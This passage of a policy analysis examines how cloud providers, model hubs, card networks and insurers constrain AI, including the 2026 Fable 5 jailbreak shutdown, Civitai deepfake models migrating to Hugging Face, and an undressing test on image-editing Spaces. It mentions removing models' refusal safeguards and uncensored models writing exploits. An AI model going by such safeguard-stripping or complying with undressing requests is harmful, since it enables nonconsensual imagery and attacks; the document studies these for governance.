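**Privacy** is the most common objection to screening. Records of who is training what could expose trade secrets, and French AI experts warned President Macron in 2024 that the American plans might have this effect. Heim and colleagues reply that a scheme limited to frontier-scale computing affects a few large companies, while privacy law mainly protects individuals. That reply applies better to the reporting of large training runs than to identity checks on ordinary foreign customers.

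**Cost** depends on the same choice. Checking the identity of one customer who is about to spend $250 million costs much less than checking every small foreign account, and Allison and Triolo doubted that checking the small accounts would always produce useful results. A provider would have to rely on customers' reports of their own security breaches and safety tests.

The hardest problem is that customers can move to providers abroad. A foreign developer that doesn't want to report to the US government can rent from a Chinese provider or one in its own country, and the US government then learns less than before. The scheme's supporters acknowledge this. Heim and colleagues say that its success depends on other countries adopting it, and Microsoft now proposes a common international baseline for when to check a customer more closely. Until such a baseline exists, the appeal of American providers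 depends on their having the best chips.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 *The Guardian*, with two Israeli news outlets, reported that Israel's military intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

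Smith said the investigators had not read the ministry's data but had worked from Microsoft's own business records, including internal messages and accounts. These showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. So a provider can sometimes enforce a rule about how customers use its service without opening their files. But Microsoft already had those records, and an earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. The change came in August, when journalists relying on leaked documents and insiders explained what the stored files were. Employees had also been protesting for months. In the terms of the two-part model, exposure was no longer just a possibility.

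The penalty was limited. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry, including those for cybersecurity, and an unnamed Israeli official told reporters that the decision did not damage the military's operational capabilities. *The Guardian*'s sources said that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft's withdrawal did not end the surveillance. Moving a stored archive is much easier than replacing a provider at short notice halfway through a training run on 50,000 chips, so a refusal could disrupt a frontier developer more than this one disrupted Unit 8200.

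### Amazon, Anthropic and Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. By the night of 12 June both models were offline worldwide.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Under US export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the country. The directive therefore barred access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Better knowledge of its customers might have let it keep serving Americans.

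Anthropic later confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government's directive was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way past the model's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and hosts its models.

What is known about how the report reached the government comes mainly from unnamed sources. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic first, and that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the jailbreak during a call with White House officials arranged to discuss something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about every laboratory's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials.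 Amazon has not confirmed any of this. It told Reuters that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, Arab News, 2026). It is also unclear whether officials had asked Amazon to test the model.

The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the directive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior officials called the export controls a last resort after hours of discussion. A source close to Anthropic told reporters that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take the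 models down, and would not explain the threat.

Anthropic and officials also disagree about the danger. Anthropic said that the jailbreak had exposed only minor software flaws, that less capable models could find the same ones, and that no model on the market could resist every jailbreak. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than its findings justified. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, and a source familiar with their thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not say what evidence supported this suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company.

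Anthropic's case is better supported than the government's, because Anthropic named the weaker models it tested and others can repeat the comparison. The government has published no equivalent evidence. Officials may still have been right to act quickly on what they knew at the time.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also rejects more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, prompt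 warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

The warning therefore changed a frontier developer's conduct within three weeks, on a matter much closer to severe risk than fake nude pictures. But no published account suggests that Amazon threatened to stop hosting Anthropic. In Zittrain's terms, Amazon was a whistleblower rather than a bouncer, and the state imposed the penalty.

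The state's procedure fell short of the standards set out earlier for private enforcers. The danger may have justified acting before a hearing, but by Anthropic's account the written directive gave no specific reason. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called its legal basis "very shaky". Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the directive. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) offers some support for his denial, reporting that the government also asked OpenAI, a competitor, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In any case, one decision would not amount to capture, but it showed every developer what officials could do without a published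 rule. *Brad Smith* (Stan, 2026) reports that Smith complained in July that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules. Proposals for an industry-run regulator followed.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the affair could also discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Developers could become less open with partner companies too, if they come to expect that a partner's test results will go straight to the White House.

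### Host, investor and competitor

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, rents it computing power, sells access to Anthropic's models, and develops its own. Each of these roles gives Amazon a different reason, unrelated to safety, to be strict or lenient.

In the two-part model, a cloud company's shares in a developer and its own competing models can greatly change when it would refuse service. In the earlier example, a company that would lose $2 billion a year by cutting off a frontier developer would do so only if the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss was above 10%. If the company also owns shares in the developer, and refusal would reduce their value by $10 billion, refusal costs $12 billion and the threshold rises to 60%. If it also has a competing model and would gain $5 billion from customers who switched to it, the net cost falls to $7 billion and the threshold to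 35%. If the gain from switching were above $12 billion, the company would profit from cutting off even a perfectly safe developer.

An outsider cannot easily tell which of these interests prevailed. Amazon's warning hurt a company in which Amazon had a large stake, which counts against the idea that investors always protect their investments. The warning might also have helped Amazon's own models, or protected the many Amazon customers whose systems a hacker could attack. Jassy may not have expected export controls. If he expected a quiet fix rather than a worldwide shutdown, raising the alarm would have seemed much less risky.

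A written test for when to report a jailbreak as an emergency would make such motives matter less. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A host that reported a low-scoring jailbreak in a competitor's model as an emergency would then be expected to explain why. But these companies host, fund and compete with one another, so an outsider should probably do the scoring in disputed cases.

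Smith suggested a more drastic solution to CNBC in December 2026, saying that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced AI should perhaps be in a national laboratory "rather than at a company like Microsoft, or AWS or Anthropic". That would remove the commercial conflict and give the government direct control of the chokepoint, but the June directive illustrated the risk of political misuse.

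### Models that are already running

Screening customers who train large models does little about what happens afterwards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines rules that apply during *inference*, when a model is in use. The main legal thresholds count only the computation used in training, but a developer can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer, sample many answers or work as an agent with tools. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model does more work on each request. By the conversion used above, 10²⁴ operations is about 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million of computing, which no provider would report.

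Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring models in use, verifying claims about them or enforcing limits on them. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already sells or runs. The ratings show only that the components exist, not that they would work as regulation. They are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

Most of that readiness depends on a cooperative *deployer*, the company that runs the model for users, and on users of low or medium skill. None of the mechanisms was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Anyone who can retrain a model can remove its built-in safeguards, although a cloud company's controls outside the model may still work.

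That dependence on cooperation is a particular problem for self-regulation, one of the four settings Ansari considers. The deployer itself decides whether to install a monitor, what the monitor looks for and whether to act on an alarm. It could also misreport which model it is running. A separate cloud host could check some of this, but it would have to deal with millions of small automated requests instead of a few large training runs. Reading those requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than counting chip-hours does. When people run a compressed model on their own computers, no host can check what they do.

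## Model hubs

People who run AI on their own computers usually download the model from a hub such as Hugging Face. Hugging Face held more than 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to a study for the nonprofit AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, *Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). In September, the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, its chief executive announced (Huang, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026).

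Besides model weights, a hub stores datasets and small add-on files called LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which adjust an image model so that it can, for example, draw a particular person. Hugging Face users can also publish a *Space*, a demonstration that runs on the company's hardware and that anyone can use in a browser. Unlike a downloaded model, a Space stops working when Hugging Face switches it off.

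### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

A model is harder to judge than a picture, which a moderator can look at and compare with a rule. Gorwa and Veale (2024) explain in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that this is because a model can contain unlawful material and is also a tool with many uses.

Models memorise some of their training data. GPT-J, an early open language model, can repeat at least 1% of its training data. If a model readily reproduces an illegal picture, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of the picture. British law on child abuse images already covers data that someone could convert into an indecent "pseudo-photograph". A model can also combine harmless material into something unlawful that was never in its training data, so a moderator with the whole dataset could still miss the problem.

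Testing a model by asking it for child abuse images may produce them. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes looking for traces of training on such images in the model's parameters and inner workings, without generating any pictures. The method still needs controlled experiments.

A hub can judge a model as a tool by what its developer intended, by what people have done with it, or by what it could do. Gorwa and Veale compare these with the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intent is the easiest to check, because the title and description often reveal it, but an uploader can write a misleading description. To learn what people have done with a model, the hub has to follow events outside its own site. A rule based on capability alone would probably ban most good image models, because a model that can draw people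 in any clothes can usually draw them nude too.

### What a hub can do, and what copying undoes

| Instrument | What the hub or uploader does | What someone with a copy can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Licence with use limits | Forbids certain uses by contract | Ignore it, unless the owner can identify and sue them |
| Access on request | Asks for contact details or admits only approved people | Pass the file on |
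| Content label | Shows a warning before the page opens | Everything |
| Automated scanning | Checks uploads or generated pictures | Generate pictures offline, or upload a disguised file |
| Removal | Deletes the page and file | Run, alter and re-upload the model |
| Disabling a demonstration | Switches off the Space | Run the model on their own or rented hardware |

Hugging Face promoted OpenRAIL, a family of licences that forbid uses such as predicting who will commit crimes or making realistic pictures of people without disclosing that the pictures are synthetic. The share of model pages on the site with such a licence rose from 0.5% in September 2022 to nearly 10% in January 2023. But a hub rarely sees how people use a model after downloading it, so it can act mainly against altered versions that users upload to the same site.

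A licence can also give a hub grounds to remove political satire. In August 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that apparently generated singing in the voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying voice software, which bans using it for religious and political activities. The published request is partly redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether it came from a government, the software's owner or someone else. A similar model named after Winnie the Pooh, a nickname Xi's critics use, disappeared without a published request. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, received a request in 2021 to remove similar programs under Chinese law, and left many of them accessible in Europe. Secrecy about who requested a removal is one of the signs of capture by a government, although two removals are too few to establish a pattern.

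**Access on request** works only if everyone who gets the file keeps it private. Hugging Face lets uploaders require contact details, but it did not verify them when Gorwa and Veale studied it, and they suggest the result may be "friction theatre". Approving each person individually is stricter but can still fail. Meta at first gave its LLaMA model only to researchers, and someone soon put it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server. If each approved person has a 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten people, 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000.

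**Content labels** protect visitors from material they don't want to see. Under the scheme in Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, a page tagged "Not For All Audiences" opens with a warning that the visitor can dismiss. The label does not protect people whose faces a tagged model can reproduce.

### How three platforms made their rules

Hugging Face had no content policy in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from an extremist message board. Kilcher let it post there over 30,000 times and then uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. After three days Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, proposed disabling the demonstration and adding warnings but keeping the model file available. Staff eventually blocked the model completely because they could find no licence or access rule that would limit it to research.

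The argument was public on the model's page, where Kilcher defended the model and one user objected that "a model is a tool". Few platforms explain their decisions so openly, but Gorwa and Veale doubt that a growing hub can debate every controversial model this way.

GitHub has dealt with dangerous tools for longer. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, a program that generated fake nudes from photographs of women. It left up a face-swapping tool whose developers had written that it was not for unethical purposes. Both tools could produce sexual fakes, but they differed in their apparent purpose.

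In 2021, GitHub caused more controversy by removing code for attacking Microsoft's Exchange email software. Hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws, but security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix exists, so that others can test their systems. Some also suspected GitHub of protecting Microsoft, its owner. After public consultation, GitHub adopted a narrower rule than it had drafted, aimed at cases where attackers use its servers to deliver malware during an attack.

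For AI tools, GitHub now judges the whole project, including its settings, marketing, documentation, links and the help its maintainers give users. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid the rule by adding a disclaimer. GitHub's enforcement has been incomplete, though. Gorwa and Veale found several DeepNude copies still on the site in autumn 2023, four years after GitHub had removed the first ones.

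Civitai, a hub for image models, launched in late 2022 with terms of service that its staff admitted copying from other sites. In 2023 it banned suggestive pictures of real people and used Amazon software to scan uploads. Staff promised to review new pictures made with models of real people before publication, but only if the uploader had marked the model as depicting a real person. Civitai also let users offer rewards for new models, including models of specific real people. When it began removing celebrity models, one user described spending an hour downloading favourites before they were deleted.

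### From Civitai to Hugging Face

Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found nearly 35,000 deepfake models, most of them on Civitai. People had already downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022.

Civitai gave uploaders brief notice before it deleted the models. Advance notice is normally a safeguard of fair enforcement, but here it also gave users time to copy the files. They organised on the chat service Discord and shared software for moving models to Hugging Face in batches.

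404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how a reporter traced the copies in July 2025. Two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had collected data from Civitai and counted at least 50,000 deleted models of real people. They supplied a spreadsheet listing each model's name, old address and *hash*, a code calculated from the file's contents. On Hugging Face the copies had names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity would not find them. But the people who saved the models had built a public index, which the reporter used to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

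At least 5,000 of roughly 50,000 models, or about 10%, were available again on one hub within about two months. This figure does not measure leakage from Civitai's ban because it counts available models, not how much people used them. Some users may have given up, and others may have kept private copies that nobody counted.

If Civitai shared its list of deleted models, other hubs could catch simple re-uploads by comparing hashes, since identical files have identical hashes. Changing even a small part of a file changes its hash, so determined uploaders could evade the check.

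Hugging Face's rules were less clear than Civitai's. *Announcing our new Community Policy* puts consent at the centre of Hugging Face's rules, including consent to how people's identities appear. But 404 Media found no explicit ban on models that reproduce a real person's likeness. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people may want to mock, but most depicted female celebrities. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models whose file names showed they were for pornography, which plainly breached the ban on sexual content made without consent.

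Hugging Face told Transformer that it was always working to identify such content and invited the publication to report any it found. After Transformer sent links, the company removed some of the models but did not ban the most active uploaders. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported new examples aimed at politicians. Most of the earlier uploaders still had accounts, though some or all of their files were gone. Like the app stores, Hugging Face mostly removed content after outsiders had compiled lists of it.

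### The AI Forensics test

In June 2026 AI Forensics tested the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. Bouchaud and Semenzin gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked for the same pose and face, "but topless". Seven of the nine produced the image. The test abused no one because the person was fictional, but the same models would work on a photograph of a classmate. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

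A wider review used a language model to read the code of nearly 500 popular Spaces that produce images or video. It found that 3% checked the finished output and none checked the user's text or picture. The review could have missed filters run by outside services that some Spaces send requests to, and the language model may have misread some code. But the seven successful requests make it unlikely that hidden filters explain most of the result.

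To learn what users wanted, AI Forensics also published its own image-editing Spaces. They looked ordinary but returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages:

- 73%, or about 790, were sexual.
- Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of the people targeted were women.
- 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, targeted a minor.

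Another AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. They call 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces as sexual. That is reasonable for openly sexual Spaces, but less so for ordinary ones. Each user got an error message, so some probably reworded their request and tried again. AI Forensics logged no accounts, to protect privacy, so the number of people who sent the requests is unknown. Users refused by ChatGPT also have a reason to come to Hugging Face, while those who only want to remove a background have plenty of other tools.

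Hugging Face acknowledged to the magazine WIRED that there was a "gap" in the safeguards some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on it, according to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan (2026), the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee. The company also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked what it had tried and how many tools it had removed. In France, the high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, the police's online reporting service and the media regulator (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

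The company's technical objection is plausible for the platform as a whole, because Spaces run too many kinds of programs for a single filter to suit them all. It is much weaker for image editors, which all take a picture and some text and return a picture. On 5 August AI Forensics updated its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), to describe a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and finds those able to make such images. Testing Spaces is different from filtering every request, but it could serve much of the same purpose. Hugging Face could suspend any Space that failed the test until its owner added a filter, and retest it whenever its code changed. A free filter for explicit images already exists, and the few Spaces that check their output typically use it.

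### Open hosting and its costs

Huang argues that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training every model from scratch, which spreads control of AI among more organisations. He also promises that Hugging Face will support other companies' chips. Nvidia has an interest in promoting open weights, because people who download models need hardware to run them, and this may make it reluctant to remove popular models.

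Openness benefits research and scrutiny whatever Nvidia's motives. AI Forensics could inspect hundreds of Spaces because their code was public, whereas outsiders can test an iPhone app but can't read the code on its server. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a language model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses a request, a kind of discovery outsiders can make only if they can examine the weights. Others then used the finding to remove safeguards from models.

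Requiring hubs to examine every upload would be expensive and might teach them little. Spending ten minutes on each of 2.9 million models would take about 480,000 hours, or a year's work for 240 people. Hubs would probably delay or refuse obscure research models more readily than popular commercial ones. Gorwa and Veale suggest cheaper steps, such as searching descriptions for suspicious words, training software to flag models for review, and hiring staff to look for violations. Hugging Face can afford these steps, with annualized revenue of about $100 million in June 2026, but Civitai had fewer than ten employees in 2023.

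The case for strict duties is strongest for Spaces, because Hugging Face supplies the computing and can stop abuse as it happens. For stored files, a duty to respond to specific reports is much less burdensome than a duty to inspect everything. But victims need a private way to complain. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a model's page opens a public discussion, which could advertise a sexual deepfake model to more people. The company has also provided an email address for safety reports.

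### Dangerous general-purpose models

Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, in July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels showed that someone had removed their safeguards. Some were versions of GLM-5.3, a capable open-weight model from China. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and that, in a separate test with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request.

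Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to break into computers. In October, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, but left up the same uploader's other unrestricted models and hacking models from other users. It did not explain the difference. It may be judging intent, accepting a model without safeguards until its owner advertises it for attacks. Such a rule does little about the danger, since models with different names can have the same abilities.

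A hub can make modified models harder to find and stop offering one-click deployment for them. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, points out that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from distributing ready-made versions on a mass scale. Ready-made versions make the most difference to criminals with little skill.

Hubs also pay for distribution, which matters most for large files. Suppose sending data costs 5 cents a gigabyte. A 200-megabyte LoRA costs 1 cent per download, so anyone can host it elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, costs $50 per download, or $500,000 for 10,000 downloads. A large developer could easily afford that, but a hobbyist who had removed the model's safeguards probably could not, and would have to persuade other users to share the load over BitTorrent. One hub,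 Shoggoth, uses similar technology and is designed so that nobody can moderate it.

A hub could therefore persuade a reputable developer to accept some conditions, such as holding a new model for a week of outside testing before anyone can download it. In the two-part model, a week's delay harms such a developer much less than losing the hub's audience would. But if the test went badly and the hub refused the model, compliance would mean not releasing it at all, and the developer could publish the weights on its own website the same day. The hub's refusal could still reduce the number of users and altered versions, but it could not keep the weights from a capable attacker.

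## Card networks and insurers

Most customers who buy subscriptions from a model hub pay by card, so a card network can cut off that income. An insurer can charge more for risky conduct or decline to cover the damage. Both can do this without understanding how an AI model works.

### From the network to the merchant

Mastercard licenses banks and has no contract with Larkfoto, the imaginary nudify app. A bank that collects card payments for sellers, called an *acquirer*, contracts with a payment processor such as Stripe, which signs up thousands of small merchants, including Larkfoto. Each contract requires the next company down the chain to follow Mastercard's rules.

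Rule 5.12.7 in the June 2025 edition of Mastercard's rulebook forbids sales that are illegal or that "in the sole discretion of the Corporation" may damage Mastercard's goodwill. One example is the sale of images of nonconsensual sexual behaviour, a category that would probably include Larkfoto's fake nudes. The rule also covers any other material that Mastercard finds unacceptable.

If a victim complains to Mastercard about Larkfoto, Mastercard notifies Larkfoto's bank, which must promptly get the practice stopped. If the bank fails, Mastercard can order an audit at the bank's expense and enter Larkfoto in a database that other banks check before accepting a merchant. It can also fine the bank $200,000 for each offending merchant. A bank that can prove the practice began less than 80 days before the notice may instead pay $2,500 a day, which would reach $200,000 on day 80. Banks usually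 require processors to reimburse these fines, and processors require the same of merchants. Visa's programme also fines the merchant's bank, according to LegitScript's *Mastercard and Visa Rules*.

The bank has little reason to defend a small merchant. If Larkfoto takes $100,000 a year through its website and the bank keeps 0.5%, the bank earns $500 a year, so one $200,000 fine would cancel 400 years of income. Suppose the bank serves ten such image sites, and one is an offender with a 20% chance of drawing a fine each year. The expected fines average $4,000 per site each year, eight times what the bank earns from each, and properly checking a site would probably cost more than $500. The bank does best to refuse all ten, including the nine harmless ones. A private fine can therefore have the side effect that Hamdani feared from legal liability.

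A refused merchant has no right to appeal to Mastercard. Only a bank can ask for a review of a fine, and it must do so within 30 days and pay a fee of up to $500. The Mastercard officer who receives the request may decline to act on it, and any decision is final.

### Pornhub and the rules for adult sites

In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub because of videos depicting sexual assault, according to Missoula Current. Within days Pornhub took down millions of videos that unverified users had uploaded. But the site also earned money from advertising sold through TrafficJunky, which still accepted cards. Mastercard (2022) told banks to suspend TrafficJunky only in August 2022, 20 months after it had cut off Pornhub, when a court ruling drew attention to the advertising income. Mastercard said this income had been "outside of our view", although the payments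 passed through its own network.

Mastercard also wrote general rules for adult sites. Verdeschi (2021) announced in *Protecting our network, protecting you* that banks would have to certify each site's controls. A site must verify the age and identity of everyone who uploads or appears in its content, review the content before publication, and resolve complaints about illegal material within seven working days. According to the *Mastercard Impact Report* from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, the rules took effect in October 2021 and let Mastercard demand a temporary login to inspect pages behind a paywall. People who appear in a video can also ask for its removal through an appeals process. This gives victims a clearer route than Apple's guidelines do, although merchants still cannot appeal to the network.

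In August 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union and groups led by sex workers asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard's rules on adult content. The ACLU's *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) argues that the rules cause sex workers substantial harm with no demonstrable benefit. Mastercard told 404 Media that its standards allow legal adult content made by consenting people. Even if the written rules do, a bank can still drop lawful performers because checking them costs more than they bring in.

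### Civitai loses its card payments

Payment companies began pressing Civitai, a hub for image models, in the spring of 2025. That April, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and guns pointed at people, along with several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still allowed content based on real people, but made it harder to find and stopped it from earning money.

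The changes did not satisfy the processor. Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor would end its service on 23 May, and blamed payment companies that treat generative AI sites as high risk even when their content is legal and moderated. The processor left a day early, without warning. Civitai refused to reverse the April rules because specialist processors required them before they would begin talks.

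The same day, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, clothed or not. The ban even covered fan art of a film character if it showed the actor's face. Civitai's old payment processor had already decided to leave. According to Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), the specialist payment companies that might replace it required the ban as one condition for continuing talks, and the ban had to be complete within the week.

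Civitai also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. The American law concerns intimate images published without consent, so it does not explain a ban on harmless portraits. The payment companies' deadline better explains the ban's breadth and timing. Civitai's announcements don't mention Visa or Mastercard, so it is unclear whether either company asked for any of this.

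Tensor.Art, a competing site, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. But 404 Media found that many of the models Civitai banned soon reappeared on Hugging Face.

Civitai had hoped to restore card payments in June, but they returned in October, and only on a separate site, Civitai Green, that allows only material suitable for work. The main site kept its adult content, according to Civitai (2025). Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) credits the deal with Stripe to improved moderation and lists celebrity-detection software among the site's controls. The loss of card payments thus had a lasting effect on models of real people, while lawful pornography remained on the main site, without ordinary card payments.

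### Steam and itch.io

Payment companies also pressed two game stores to remove material that one of the stores considered lawful. The campaign group Collective Shout had lobbied the payment companies. In July 2025 Steam, the largest store for PC games, told developers to comply with the standards of payment processors and banks and removed some sex games, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*. Itch.io, a store for independent games, then hid more than 20,000 titles from its listings, as Notebookcheck reported. It later began to restore the free ones.

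Mastercard denied responsibility in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), saying that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game sites, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, disputed this in a statement in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). Valve said it had told payment processors that it tries to sell only games that are legal to distribute, but they rejected this argument, citing Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand. Valve had asked to speak to Mastercard directly, but Mastercard did not contact it.

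Both accounts could be accurate, because a bank that faces a fine under a vague rule will ban more than the network asked for, even if Mastercard never evaluated any games itself. But Mastercard's claim that it allows all lawful purchases does not match its rulebook, which lets it forbid lawful sales that might embarrass it.

The chain also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Valve heard from processors, which pointed to a Mastercard rule, and Mastercard would not talk to Valve. But Mastercard's conduct does not fit the definition of capture well, because nobody had to divert Rule 5.12.7 from a public purpose. The rule openly protects Mastercard's goodwill, and a campaign that threatens the brand can trigger it whether the target is a deepfake model or a lawful game.

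### The attorneys general and nudify tools

In August 2025, 47 state and territory attorneys general asked payment companies to act against nonconsensual deepfakes (NAAG, *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms*, 2025). In a letter to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple, they asked how each company finds and cuts off sellers of deepfake tools, and wanted the companies to look for such sellers instead of waiting for complaints (State Attorneys General, 2025). Many would be easy to find, since some of the sites display card and wallet logos, as Payment Expert (2025) noted.

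The letter was a request, though the South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025) warned of "potential legal consequences". Five of the six companies did not immediately answer questions from Payments Dive. The following January, the Tech Transparency Project still found dozens of undressing apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, so the letter had not stopped these two companies, both named in it, from earning money from such apps.

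Card networks are well equipped to deal with openly advertised nudify sites, because an investigator can find one with a search engine, buy a subscription and trace the payment to the seller's bank. They are less well equipped to deal with dangerous capabilities, because a payment does not show how a subscriber uses a chatbot, and their experts specialize in fraud rather than model testing.

The fines are also badly suited to large AI companies. If a frontier developer took $5 billion a year in card payments and its bank kept 0.5%, the bank would earn $25 million a year from the developer, and a $200,000 fine would cost it about three days of that income. Mastercard could threaten the bank's licence instead, but would then risk its own fees from the developer's customers. Even if the developer could no longer take any card payments, business customers could still pay by bank transfer, and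 investors could still finance the next training run.

### Exclusions from ordinary insurance

Businesses buy general liability insurance against claims that they have injured people, damaged property or harmed someone through what they publish. Insurers wrote most of these policies without AI in mind, so they could have to cover AI losses they never charged for. They have begun to add exclusions for these losses.

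Many insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the analytics company Verisk that is unrelated to the international standards body ISO. The office's optional AI exclusions became available in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. A narrower form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which typically includes libel and some invasions of privacy. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reported strong interest from insurers. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* later found that insurers had begun adding exclusions to contracts.

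If a woman sues Larkfoto for invading her privacy with a fake nude, an insurer whose policy has the narrow exclusion can refuse to pay. Larkfoto's owners then have more to lose, which might persuade them to add a filter. If the owners have no money, though, they lose little and the victim gets nothing. The exclusion also applies whether or not Larkfoto has a filter, so the insurer doesn't reward the owners for installing one.

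Fenwick compares this with the history of cyber insurance. Insurers first discovered that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses, then excluded those losses, and later sold separate cyber cover. A separate policy gives the insurer a reason to ask about a customer's precautions.

### AIUC-1

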